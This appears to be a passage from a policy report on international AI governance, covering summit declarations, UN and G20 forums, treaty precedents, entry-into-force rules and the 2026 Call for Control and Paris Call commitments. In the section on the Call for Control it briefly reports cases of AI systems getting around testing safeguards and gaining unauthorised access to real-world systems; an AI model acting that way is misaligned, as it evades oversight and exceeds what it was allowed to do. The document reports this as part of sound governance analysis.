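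By the 1996 definition, the Paris and New Delhi texts are both shallow, because neither makes a government do much that it would not have done anyway. CSIS found few concrete actions in the Paris statement, and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign it because it was so vague. The United States still did not sign it in 2025. The number of countries rose from 58 in Paris to 90 in New Delhi while safety and governance dropped out of the text, which seems to support the trade-off. But because both texts are shallow, the comparison is better evidence that particular subjects and words can put a government off than that demanding commitments do.

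Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the host, the theme and Britain's position also changed between the summits. India had co-chaired the Paris summit and signed its statement, which limits how much the change of host can explain. But France and India wanted different things from their own summits, and the Trump administration was still new when the Paris summit took place. A future host could learn more by asking each government to mark, in writing, the phrases it cannot accept. If the United States marked "governance" but not "safety", the coalition would know which word to change.

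### Whether a thin text is worth having

One argument for a thin text is that very little else brings these governments together. The New Delhi endorsers include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran. A government that has signed one text also has less reason to boycott the next meeting. Vague phrases can also be useful later. A negotiator can use "secure, trustworthy and robust" to ask how anyone would know that a model is robust, which leads to testing.

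Critics reply that these meetings take governments' time and attention away from making real rules. After New Delhi, Amnesty International complained of "soft governance instruments" and asked states to "adopt binding guardrails" instead. Weak declarations can also discourage the governments that want to do more. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits because the results were so meagre.

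The more serious danger is that a text with little substance lowers the starting point for the next one, because diplomats like to reuse wording that everyone has already accepted. When Switzerland prepares the 2027 summit, the most widely endorsed text it can copy will be the New Delhi text, which doesn't contain the words "safety" or "risk". Any government that wants to restore those words will have to argue for them, and the 39 countries that endorsed only the New Delhi text may see them as new demands.

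A declaration with few commitments is probably worth signing if it takes little time and does not replace a stronger one. The coalition should first finish its own agreement on testing and incident reports, then ask the wider summit to "take note of" it. The United States could accept that wording without endorsing the agreement. The agreement's obligations would remain intact, and it would be mentioned in a text that nearly everyone had signed.

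## Choosing the forum, the voting rule and the legal form

Once a coalition has agreed on the wording, it has to decide where to adopt the text, which voting rule to use, and whether to make it a treaty. These choices determine whether a power that rejects the agreement can block it or only decline to join.

### What one state can block under each rule

Under a consensus rule, any participant can block a text by formally objecting. Often the threat of an objection is enough to get wording removed, because the others will give up a sentence to save the rest. Supporters reply that the states most able to wreck an agreement have at least tolerated whatever passes. This matters a lot for containing dangerous models, where one careless state can put everyone at risk.

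Under majority voting, no single state can veto a decision. The UN General Assembly decides most questions by a simple majority of the states present and voting, and important ones by two thirds. But outside the UN's own affairs its resolutions are only recommendations, so a state that loses the vote can ignore the result. A state that opposes a measure can also withhold money or put pressure on smaller states before the vote, as the United States did over shipping emissions in 2025.

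Willing states can also start their own treaty process. The host invites governments that accept the aim, and those governments choose the voting rule. A refusing power then either stays away or attends and loses the vote. It cannot stop the treaty from entering into force unless the drafters allow it to, but the treaty does not bind it.

Governments can move a blocked text to a forum with a different voting rule. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. This only works once the text is finished, so it doesn't help when a state blocks agreement while governments are still deciding what to negotiate.

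### The UN route

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually called resolution 79/325, created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly adopted it without a vote in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years and publish an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The dialogue meets for up to two days a year. Its co-chairs write the summary themselves, so no government can delay it, but the summary is not a text that governments have agreed to. Neither body may deal with military AI.

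These limits were probably among the concessions made to avoid a vote. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The EU was pleased by the consensus.

The consensus ended less than six months later, in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members. Its representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States lost by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine objected to an expert whom Russia had nominated. The Republic reported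 that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

The United States openly opposed the panel but could not stop it. However, 72 of the 193 members did not vote, and appointing 40 experts imposes no obligations on AI companies. A vote on compulsory testing would probably be much closer. The AI resolution in the Second Committee in November 2026 divided governments far more than the panel did.

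A state that loses a vote can still do damage through the budget. Under Resolution 79/325, the panel and the dialogue get no new UN money and rely on support "within existing resources" and voluntary contributions. The United States is responsible for 22% of the UN's regular budget, so late US payment alone could leave both bodies short of staff.

The dialogue's first session, in Geneva in July 2026, showed that the UN can bring in governments that no other forum can. Secretary-General Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in a discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Including them may also be why the results were thin, since many had no settled position to negotiate from.

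The dialogue's future is uncertain. Experts at a meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that it has a mandate for only one more session. The resolution is slightly looser, since it convenes the dialogue "annually" but arranges only the 2026 and 2027 sessions. It leaves any continuation to the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology. That review is due in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, where a majority can renew the dialogue over American objections if someone organises one.

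Before then, the co-chairs of the second session have to consult governments "to agree on common understandings". If they take "agree" to mean consensus, the United States will gain a veto it did not have over the Geneva summary. A coalition should ask the co-chairs to record which points most governments support and who disagrees, instead of searching for words that everyone can accept.

In the Security Council, by contrast, a decision needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it unless it is procedural, such as a decision to hold a meeting. France held the presidency in September 2026, so it could arrange a meeting on frontier AI on the 23rd regardless of the United States' view of the subject. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the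 General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Four outside speakers briefed the Council: Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. It also reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

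Two permanent members made clear they did not want the Council to go much further. Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's representative said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue should rest on consensus (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Xinhua, in Chinese).

The Council would nevertheless be the quickest route to a measure like Amodei's ban. Its decisions can bind every UN member at once, without ratification. In resolution 1540 of 2004, it required all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could require laws against using AI to build such weapons. The United States might even support it, since Trump offered in September 2025 to lead an effort to use AI to enforce the existing ban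 on biological weapons. But a general duty to test frontier models would almost certainly meet a veto.

Guterres made the most ambitious request two months later, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026. He asked governments to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", with common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted it developed within a year. The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation should include "common baselines for frontier AI systems", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

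A year is a very short time for UN negotiations. Governments decided in principle to create a panel and a dialogue in September 2024 but took until August 2025, eleven months, to agree on their terms of reference, even though those bodies have no power over anyone. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take up the work. The Assembly could just about adopt a voluntary framework by majority during the 2027 review, but it could not conclude a treaty in that time.

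### The G20 under South Africa, the United States and Britain

The G20 has the right members for an agreement on frontier AI, and it has agreed on AI before. In 2019, during Trump's first term, its members, including the United States and China, welcomed voluntary AI principles based on the OECD's. The G20 works by consensus, but it has no charter defining consensus, so the country in the chair has more discretion than most accounts of the rule suggest.

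The United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 and told South Africa, the host, that it would accept only a statement in the chair's own name. South Africa published a leaders' declaration anyway, on the first day, with a passage on AI and support for an initiative to spread its use in Africa. Argentina did not endorse the declaration either. Because the declaration had no legal force and required little of anyone, it shows only that a determined chair can issue one without the G20's largest member, not that the G20 could make that member do anything.

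The United States took over the G20 presidency for 2026 and used the chair's powers to leave South Africa out of the meetings and cut the agenda to deregulation, energy supply and new technology. It planned the leaders' summit for mid-December 2026. A chair that wants AI adoption but dislikes AI rules can keep safety off the agenda for a year without vetoing anything.

Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to bring international AI standards to the group, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). As chair, Britain can put testing back on the agenda. But it sided with the United States on both the Paris and New Delhi texts, so it seems unlikely to publish a declaration over American objections. A coalition could more usefully ask Britain for a technical working group on tests and incident formats, because governments could adopt the group's results at home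 without a G20 decision.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

A strict consensus rule has slowed the talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Governments first agreed to discuss the subject there in 2013, but they did not agree to start work on rules until 21 November 2026.

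The overwhelming majority wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish the treaty within a year. Russian objections left the conference with a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) also reports that the talks failed to agree on a mandate for a binding ban.

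The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) names the United States alongside Russia as a reluctant military power. The Science Diplomat reported in November 2026 that Washington had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. The new talks aim for a result by 2028, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Because the mandate repeats the consensus rule, any one of the 128 parties can block that result too.

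A serious argument for staying in this forum is that Russia, China, India, Israel and the United States are all in it, and a ban without the main producers of autonomous weapons might restrain only countries that were never going to build them. But the forum last restricted a type of weapon in 1996, and after thirteen years the military powers have accepted no limits on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on these weapons and only three voted against, so supporters have more than enough votes to start a separate process.

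Civilian AI is changing much faster than these talks moved, so a coalition that enters consensus talks should announce in advance the date on which it will take its text to another forum.

### Five treaties made without a major power

Governments have often gone ahead without the United States. The table compares five well-documented cases, though the last is too recent to say much about its effects.

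| Treaty | Votes and ratifications | What the United States controlled | Whether US behaviour changed | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Convention, 1997 | 122 signatures in December 1997; more than 160 parties by 2025 | Millions of stockpiled mines, and the minefield question in Korea | Partly: it stopped making mines and almost stopped using them, but approved mines for Ukraine in 2024 | Moderate; its first limits date from 1992 |
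| Rome Statute, 1998 | 120 to 7, with 21 abstentions; 125 parties by 2025 | The largest forces stationed abroad, and a veto over Security Council referrals | It went back and forth between limited help and sanctions | Strong that the court can operate; weak that it restrains the United States |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Adopted by consensus; 192 parties | 36% of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions | No clear effect | Moderate for members; weak for the United States |
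| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 158 to 3, with 5 abstentions; 178 ratifications by 2025; not in force | One of the two largest arsenals, and one of 44 required ratifications | No explosive tests between 1992 and late 2025 | Weak that the treaty caused this |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | 124 to 0, with 11 abstentions, in committee; needs 60 ratifications | A large share of global health funding and of the drug industry | It had already announced that it would leave the World Health Organization | Too early to judge |

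The Mine Ban Convention is the most encouraging case. It followed consensus negotiations in 1996 that produced only partial limits on landmines, under the same weapons convention where states now discuss autonomous weapons. Canada then invited willing governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a full ban. The final negotiations, in Oslo, allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay before the ban took effect, and left when the others refused. If the Oslo negotiations had required consensus, the treaty would have included those concessions or would not have existed.

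Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Supporters also credit the treaty with stigmatizing mines even among countries that haven't joined, and American restraint is consistent with this. However, the United States stopped exporting mines five years before the treaty existed, so some of that restraint has other causes. Russia, which also hasn't joined, has weakened the treaty. After it invaded Ukraine and used mines on a large scale, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to withdraw. Members that face a dangerous non-member may conclude that keeping their commitment is too risky.

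The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, shows that a power that stays out of a treaty can actively oppose it. The court can try a citizen of any country for crimes committed on a member's territory, which the United States regarded as jurisdiction without its consent. The United States pressed more than a hundred governments to sign agreements not to hand over Americans, and it imposed sanctions on court officials in 2020 and again in 2025. Yet in 2005 it abstained when the Security Council voted to refer the killings in Darfur to the court, which allowed the referral to pass. Its hostility seems to depend on who might be prosecuted. An AI agreement that applied to American models sold in members' markets would be open to the same objection about consent.

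The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that countries with Kyoto Protocol targets cut their domestic emissions by about 7% on average. Their carbon footprint, which includes emissions from making imported goods, did not fall, because they had in effect bought more of their carbon-intensive goods from countries without targets. An AI coalition could lose risky work to outsiders in the same way if it regulates only the training done in its members' territory and not the models sold there.

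The nuclear test ban treaty has worked quite well without ever becoming law. India blocked it in 1996 in a body that works by consensus, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. Even so, only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon this century, and a preparatory commission runs a worldwide monitoring network that detected all six of its tests. The United States hosts some of the stations and has helped pay for them. Nobody can say how much of the restraint is due to the treaty, since the United States had already stopped testing and computer simulation reduced the need for tests. The network is good evidence that states can build a monitoring system before a treaty takes effect, and that a state that rejects the treaty may still support the monitoring. An office that collects reports of AI incidents could begin in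 the same way.

The Pandemic Agreement is a useful precedent because its politics are so recent. The Trump administration withdrew from the negotiations in January 2025, and the other governments finished without it four months later. They adopted a text quickly by postponing the hardest subject, an annex on how countries share samples of dangerous germs and what they get in return, such as a share of the vaccines. But the agreement could not open for signature until governments had settled the annex, so anyone unhappy with the annex could delay the whole treaty. A coalition that wants to add a capacity fund later should make sure that its testing rules can take effect before the fund is agreed.

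These cases make success look more likely than it is, because all five treaties reached a finished text and attempts that failed earlier are much harder to find and count. They still show that a major power's refusal doesn't prevent other governments from adopting a treaty or, if the text allows it, bringing it into force. The evidence that such treaties change the absent power's behaviour is much weaker.

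### How an entry-into-force rule can create a veto

The Kyoto Protocol entered into force and the nuclear test ban treaty did not, because the two treaties set different conditions for entry into force. The test ban needs ratification by all 44 states on a list of countries that had nuclear reactors at the time. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Any one of the nine states would be enough to keep the treaty out of force.

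The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only once at least 55 states had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The rule was meant to protect members from having to cut emissions while most of their competitors did nothing.

The United States accounted for 36.1% of those emissions. When it refused in 2001, the remaining countries accounted for 63.9%, which was 8.9 points above the 55% required. Any country with a share larger than 8.9% could then block the treaty alone. Russia had 17.4%, so without it the others would have reached at most 46.5%.

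Japan, with 8.5%, nearly had the same power. If only Japan and the United States had refused, 55.4% would have remained. But Australia, with 2.1%, also refused, which reduced the available total to 61.8%. Japan's refusal would then have left only 53.3%. Japan ratified in 2002, which left everyone waiting for Russia.

Under such a rule, when one large state refuses to join, the next largest gains bargaining power, and Russia used it during the wait. Negotiators had already nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for its forests. In May 2004 the EU settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised the same day to speed up ratification. Russia ratified in November 2004, which raised the total from 44.2% to 61.6%, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

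A drafter could copy this rule for AI, using computing power instead of emissions. The table shows what would happen with a 55% threshold. The computing and model shares are those used earlier, and the shares of world output are approximate 2025 figures at market exchange rates.

| What the rule measures | US share | Share left without the United States | Can the rest reach 55%? |
|---|---|---|---|
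| 1990 emissions (Kyoto) | 36% | 64% | Yes, but only with Russia |
| Computing power in large AI clusters | 75% | 25% | No |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 55% | 45% | No |
| World economic output | 26% | 74% | Yes |

If the threshold were measured in computing power, the United States would have a veto at any level above 25%. Lowering the threshold to 20% would remove that veto but put China, with 15%, in Russia's old position, because only 10% would remain without both countries. Neither country could block the agreement if the threshold were 10% or less, but reaching even 10% would require every other country to ratify, so the rule would be pointless.

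Measuring computing power is also difficult. Kyoto's negotiators could attach an official table of each country's 1990 emissions, so nobody could argue about the total later. No such table exists for computing power, and a state could delay the agreement by disputing its own figure.

Share of world output is a better measure if the coalition's main tool is access to its members' markets. Without the United States, 74% of world output remains, 19 points above the threshold. The EU has about 18% and China about 17%, so neither could block the agreement alone. Counting ratifications is simpler still and is enough for testing and incident reports, whose benefits add up as countries join.

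A high threshold for entry into force makes sense for duties to contain dangerous models, because these duties protect members little if one important state stays out. The coalition can put them in a separate protocol that takes effect only when the United States and China have both joined. Each country could then block the protocol but not the rest of the agreement, which could take effect after, say, ten ratifications.

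### The Council of Europe's convention as a test

The Council of Europe's convention avoids the Kyoto problem because its entry-into-force rule counts ratifications without weighting them by a country's size or computing power. It is still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature, for reasons that illustrate what a legal form can and can't do.

Its duties go beyond the risk measures described earlier. Each party must uphold seven principles, including transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability. When an AI system could significantly affect someone's human rights, the party must ensure that there is a record of how the system was used and that the person has enough information to challenge the decision and a way to complain. People should also know when they are dealing with a machine. Each party must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban,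 but decides for itself which ones. Each party must also have an independent body to supervise compliance at home.

The convention has very little international supervision. The parties can make recommendations when they meet, but no inspector or court can establish that one of them has broken the convention, and parties that disagree about its meaning are supposed to negotiate. Because of this and the exemptions for national security, defence and research, a government could host a developer of dangerous frontier models, do nothing about the models before release and still comply.

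Some of these gaps stem from the negotiations, in which the United States took part under Biden. The United States and several other governments wanted the treaty to cover only public authorities, while the EU wanted it to cover companies too. The compromise let each party choose how to deal with companies. Other governments therefore accepted a weaker text partly to accommodate the United States, which has still not ratified it, though the compromise may also have helped bring in Japan, Canada and Britain.

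Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who contributed to the drafting, told Reuters in September 2024 that the principles were so broad and so full of caveats that they might not be enforceable. Defenders usually argue that a framework has to be loose for countries with very different legal systems to join, and that the parties can add detail later. But an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so if the United States ratified, it could veto any later attempt to strengthen the main text. A protocol among willing parties would be a safer way to add duties.

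The ratification record is poor, and the United States is not the cause. Apart from the EU, the signatories in the Dutch Treaty Database are 15 Council of Europe members outside the EU and five countries from other regions. No EU member state has signed individually, because the EU joined on behalf of all 27. The three ratifications required from Council of Europe member states must therefore come from the other 19, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland or Ukraine, which excludes most of Europe's larger countries. Counting the EU's own ratification, the convention needs four more, and the three slowest could all depend on the parliaments of small countries that have no frontier AI developer and no urgent reason to act.

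The EU is the only party to have ratified the convention. The European Parliament approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ratification may have changed little in practice, because the EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through its existing AI Act. The act's main duties are its obligations for high-risk systems, which the EU has just postponed by 16 months, according to Tanner and colleagues.

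The convention still has some value. Four more ratifications would give AI its first treaty body, with a regular meeting at which parties have to explain themselves, and a coalition member that has signed could help fairly easily by ratifying. But because the convention is about rights, its meeting would be an awkward place to negotiate the testing of frontier models.

### Picking a legal form that can start quickly

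A coalition that wants testing and incident reports is therefore better off with a short agreement of its own, which can be a treaty or a voluntary text. A treaty is harder for a new government to abandon, and in many countries it gives ministers a reason to pass the laws that make developers comply. A voluntary text can take effect the day governments sign it, while even the Mine Ban Convention, which counts as a fast treaty, took about 29 months from Canada's invitation to entry into force.

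States can get some of both through provisional application, in which they agree to follow a treaty from signature while their parliaments are still considering it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main set of world trade rules after the Second World War, applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Some constitutions don't allow provisional application, so the treaty would have to let each signatory opt out of it.

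The legal form also affects whether the United States could join later. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, which few AI agreements are likely to get. But presidents can accept some agreements on their own authority when existing US law lets the government carry them out. President Obama joined the Minamata Convention on mercury this way in 2013, and the Paris climate agreement in 2016. The US testing centre already evaluates models under agreements with developers, so a coalition could word the testing duty so that such agreements would satisfy it. However, a later president can leave just as easily, as Trump has twice done with the Paris agreement.

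## What willing states and companies agreed in 2026, and how to score it

Two voluntary texts from the autumn of 2026 come close to the short agreement on testing and incident reports that a coalition would want. Governments wrote both, and neither has US or Chinese signatures. Leaders of about 20 countries published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September, and in November France brought together governments and AI companies to support the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Neither text creates legal duties, so their value depends on how exact the promises are and whether anyone can check them.

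### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland and Norway launched the call on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The signatories pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They made three demands, which appear in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026):

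- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

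The leaders addressed their demand for mandatory testing to companies, but only a law can make testing mandatory, and no leader promised to pass one. The offer of expertise to all regions is a small form of capacity-building, which may help explain why Kenya and South Africa signed.

The first list had leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries a day later. About 30 had signed by 2 November, according to *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (Teraz.sk, 2026), so the list grew by about half in six weeks.

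The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing at the launch. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* warned against reading France's absence as opposition, and France later joined. Negotiators should not assume that the other absent countries were opposed either, except for the United States, whose absence Trump explained at the UN the next day.

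### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, many of whom joined by video. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands has published in full, makes three main commitments, on evaluation, responsibility and information sharing.

The signatories committed to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They singled out cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, which the New Delhi signatories had left out. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. The repository is one of the easier promises to check, since anyone will be able to see whether it exists and what it contains.

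On responsibility, all signatories promised to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. They did not specify which country's authorities count. If an American company only has to follow American standards, the promise adds little where the United States has set none. Governments also recognised a need for laws on who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, but did not promise to pass any.

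The developers of frontier models accepted several duties of their own:

- They will disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks.
- They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- They will build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
- They will work on a governance structure with clear responsibilities, enough resources and independent oversight.

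The shutdown duty is the strongest of these because it applies before release, a stage at which the Council of Europe's convention largely exempts developers. The duty can't cover a model that someone has stolen or downloaded, since the developer no longer controls the copy. The developers acknowledged the danger of users stripping safeguards from open models, but made no specific promise about it.

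The duty on outside evaluation is much weaker. The text adds a second qualifier, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", after "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". A company that allows no outside evaluation of its models today could therefore carry on and claim to have kept its word.

On information sharing, the signatories committed in general terms to reporting and early warning, but the details are tentative. They "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments made one firm promise here, to offer secure channels for whistleblowers. An employee in San Francisco could use a Canadian channel to report a danger, but Canada could do little if their employer then fired them.

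Two demands from September are missing from the November text. Testing is no longer "mandatory", and the possible international institution has become a possible mechanism for cooperation. The companies may have wanted these changes, but the group of governments that signed had also partly changed. Of the 20 countries that launched the Call for Control, only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway appear on the published Paris lists.

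### Who signed in Paris

The official lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) came out on the day of the meeting, with a note that its list was "being updated". The Dutch list followed the next morning.

| List | States | Companies | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 9 November | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Domyn, Sakana AI | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri |
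| Netherlands, 10 November | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | The same, without Sakana AI | None listed |

The three extra states most likely joined overnight, which makes nine in total. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, may have withdrawn, or Dutch officials may have left it out, so the number of companies is nine or ten. News reports that mention six countries rely on the first list.

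The published versions also differ in wording. In the Dutch version and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want quick results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version leaves out "verification". The difference does little harm because the word creates no duty in that sentence. But a coalition that wants firmer promises should agree on one authentic text before anyone publishes it.

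Britain's signature is the most interesting because this time it signed without the United States, after making the same choice as Washington on both the Paris statement of 2025 and the New Delhi Declaration. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The signature makes it somewhat more likely that he would defy the United States as G20 chair, though one signature on a voluntary text doesn't show that he would.

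US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Google, Meta and China did not sign either. Bessent's presence suggests that the US government wanted to keep track of what American companies were promising. A coalition can use such meetings to talk to US officials without weakening the text for them.

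### Scoring obligation, precision and delegation

Diplomats tend to describe any new text as historic and critics tend to call it empty, so a negotiator needs a more consistent way to compare texts. Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues (2000) proposed one in *The Concept of Legalization*. They rated international agreements on three qualities:

- Obligation is how firmly a commitment binds those who accept it.
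- Precision is how clearly the rules define what they require, allow or forbid.
- Delegation is how much authority the parties give to others to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or make further rules.

Obligation, precision and delegation are matters of degree, and each can vary independently. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, for example, is high in obligation but low in precision and delegation, and the Montreal Protocol added precision. Technical standards are often very precise but oblige nobody to follow them.

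The table uses a simplified scale from 0 to 3 for obligation, precision and delegation. For obligation, 0 means signatories avoid any commitment, 1 means they recommend something, 2 means they make a political promise, and 3 means they accept a legal duty. For precision, 0 means nobody could tell whether a signatory had complied, 1 means the text names a kind of action, 2 means it also specifies most of who must do what and when, and 3 means it leaves little room for argument. For delegation, 0 means nobody outside the signatories has a role, 1 means outsiders can evaluate or advise if the signatory agrees, 2 means they can check compliance by right, and 3 means they can make binding decisions.

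| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration | 0: "voluntary" | 0: "secure, trustworthy and robust" | 0: "take note of" a network of scientific institutions |
| Call for Control | 1: "call for" | 1: "mandatory pre-deployment testing" | 0: "explore creating an international institution" |
| Paris Call, governments | 2: "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" | 1: "a common framework" | 0: "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
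| Paris Call, developers | 2: "commit to disclose" | 1: "where appropriate" | 1: "qualified independent evaluators" |

Some of these scores are debatable. Scored alone, the developers' shutdown duty would deserve a 2 for precision, because it covers a specific action at specific stages. Someone who counts only legal duties would score all three texts close to zero for obligation. On the same scale, the Council of Europe's convention gets a 3 for obligation but no more than a 1 for precision, and its regular meeting of parties gives outsiders almost no authority.

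The scores also leave out who signed and how much the signatories had to change. The New Delhi Declaration has the lowest scores but the most endorsers, including both leading AI powers. At most nine states back the Paris Call, which has the highest scores, and none of them hosts a company at the level of OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies did sign it, but the table can't show that.

Precision is probably the best quality to improve first for a coalition that hopes to attract the United States later. Raising the obligation score would require a treaty, and raising the delegation score would require an outside body, which US officials could call centralised control. Governments could increase precision without either, by replacing "where appropriate" with a list of the model capabilities that trigger outside evaluation and by setting a date for the repository to open.

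### What a company's signature adds when its government stays out

Four of the ten companies on the Canadian list are American: Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their signatures give the coalition some influence over models that its members can't regulate before release. For example, a developer can allow a test of a model inside its Californian laboratory, even though France can't order one.

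Employees can also cite a company's signature in internal arguments, and journalists can ask whether the company kept its promise. In the United States, regulators can treat a false public promise to customers as a deceptive practice, but enforcing the Paris Call this way would depend on the US government, which declined to sign it.

However, a company can leave an agreement whenever it likes, and it has little reason to sign anything that would put it behind its rivals. Google and Meta can make no commitments and continue to compete. A company's home government could also stop it from keeping its commitments, for instance by classifying details of a model's cyber capabilities.

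Washington has meanwhile obtained its own promises from AI companies. The largest ones signed an accord on self-regulation at the White House in late September, which Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026) described as "moral". According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies, including Google and Meta, then agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. That deadline is more precise than anything in the Paris Call. Washington therefore doesn't seem to object to outside checks as long as it asks for them itself. A coalition could ask the companies to share a summary of these audits instead of creating a rival procedure.

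### How the Seoul commitments turned out

The best evidence on company promises comes from the Seoul summit of May 2024. Twenty companies eventually signed, including several from China, South Korea and the Middle East. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, explaining how it would identify severe risks and what it would do about them.

By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published a frontier safety policy, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so before the Seoul summit. Several of the other nine published theirs in the last days before the deadline, and xAI had only a draft ready, which it replaced in August 2025. The Seoul promise seems to have changed what some companies did, although many could also see that legislators were preparing similar rules.

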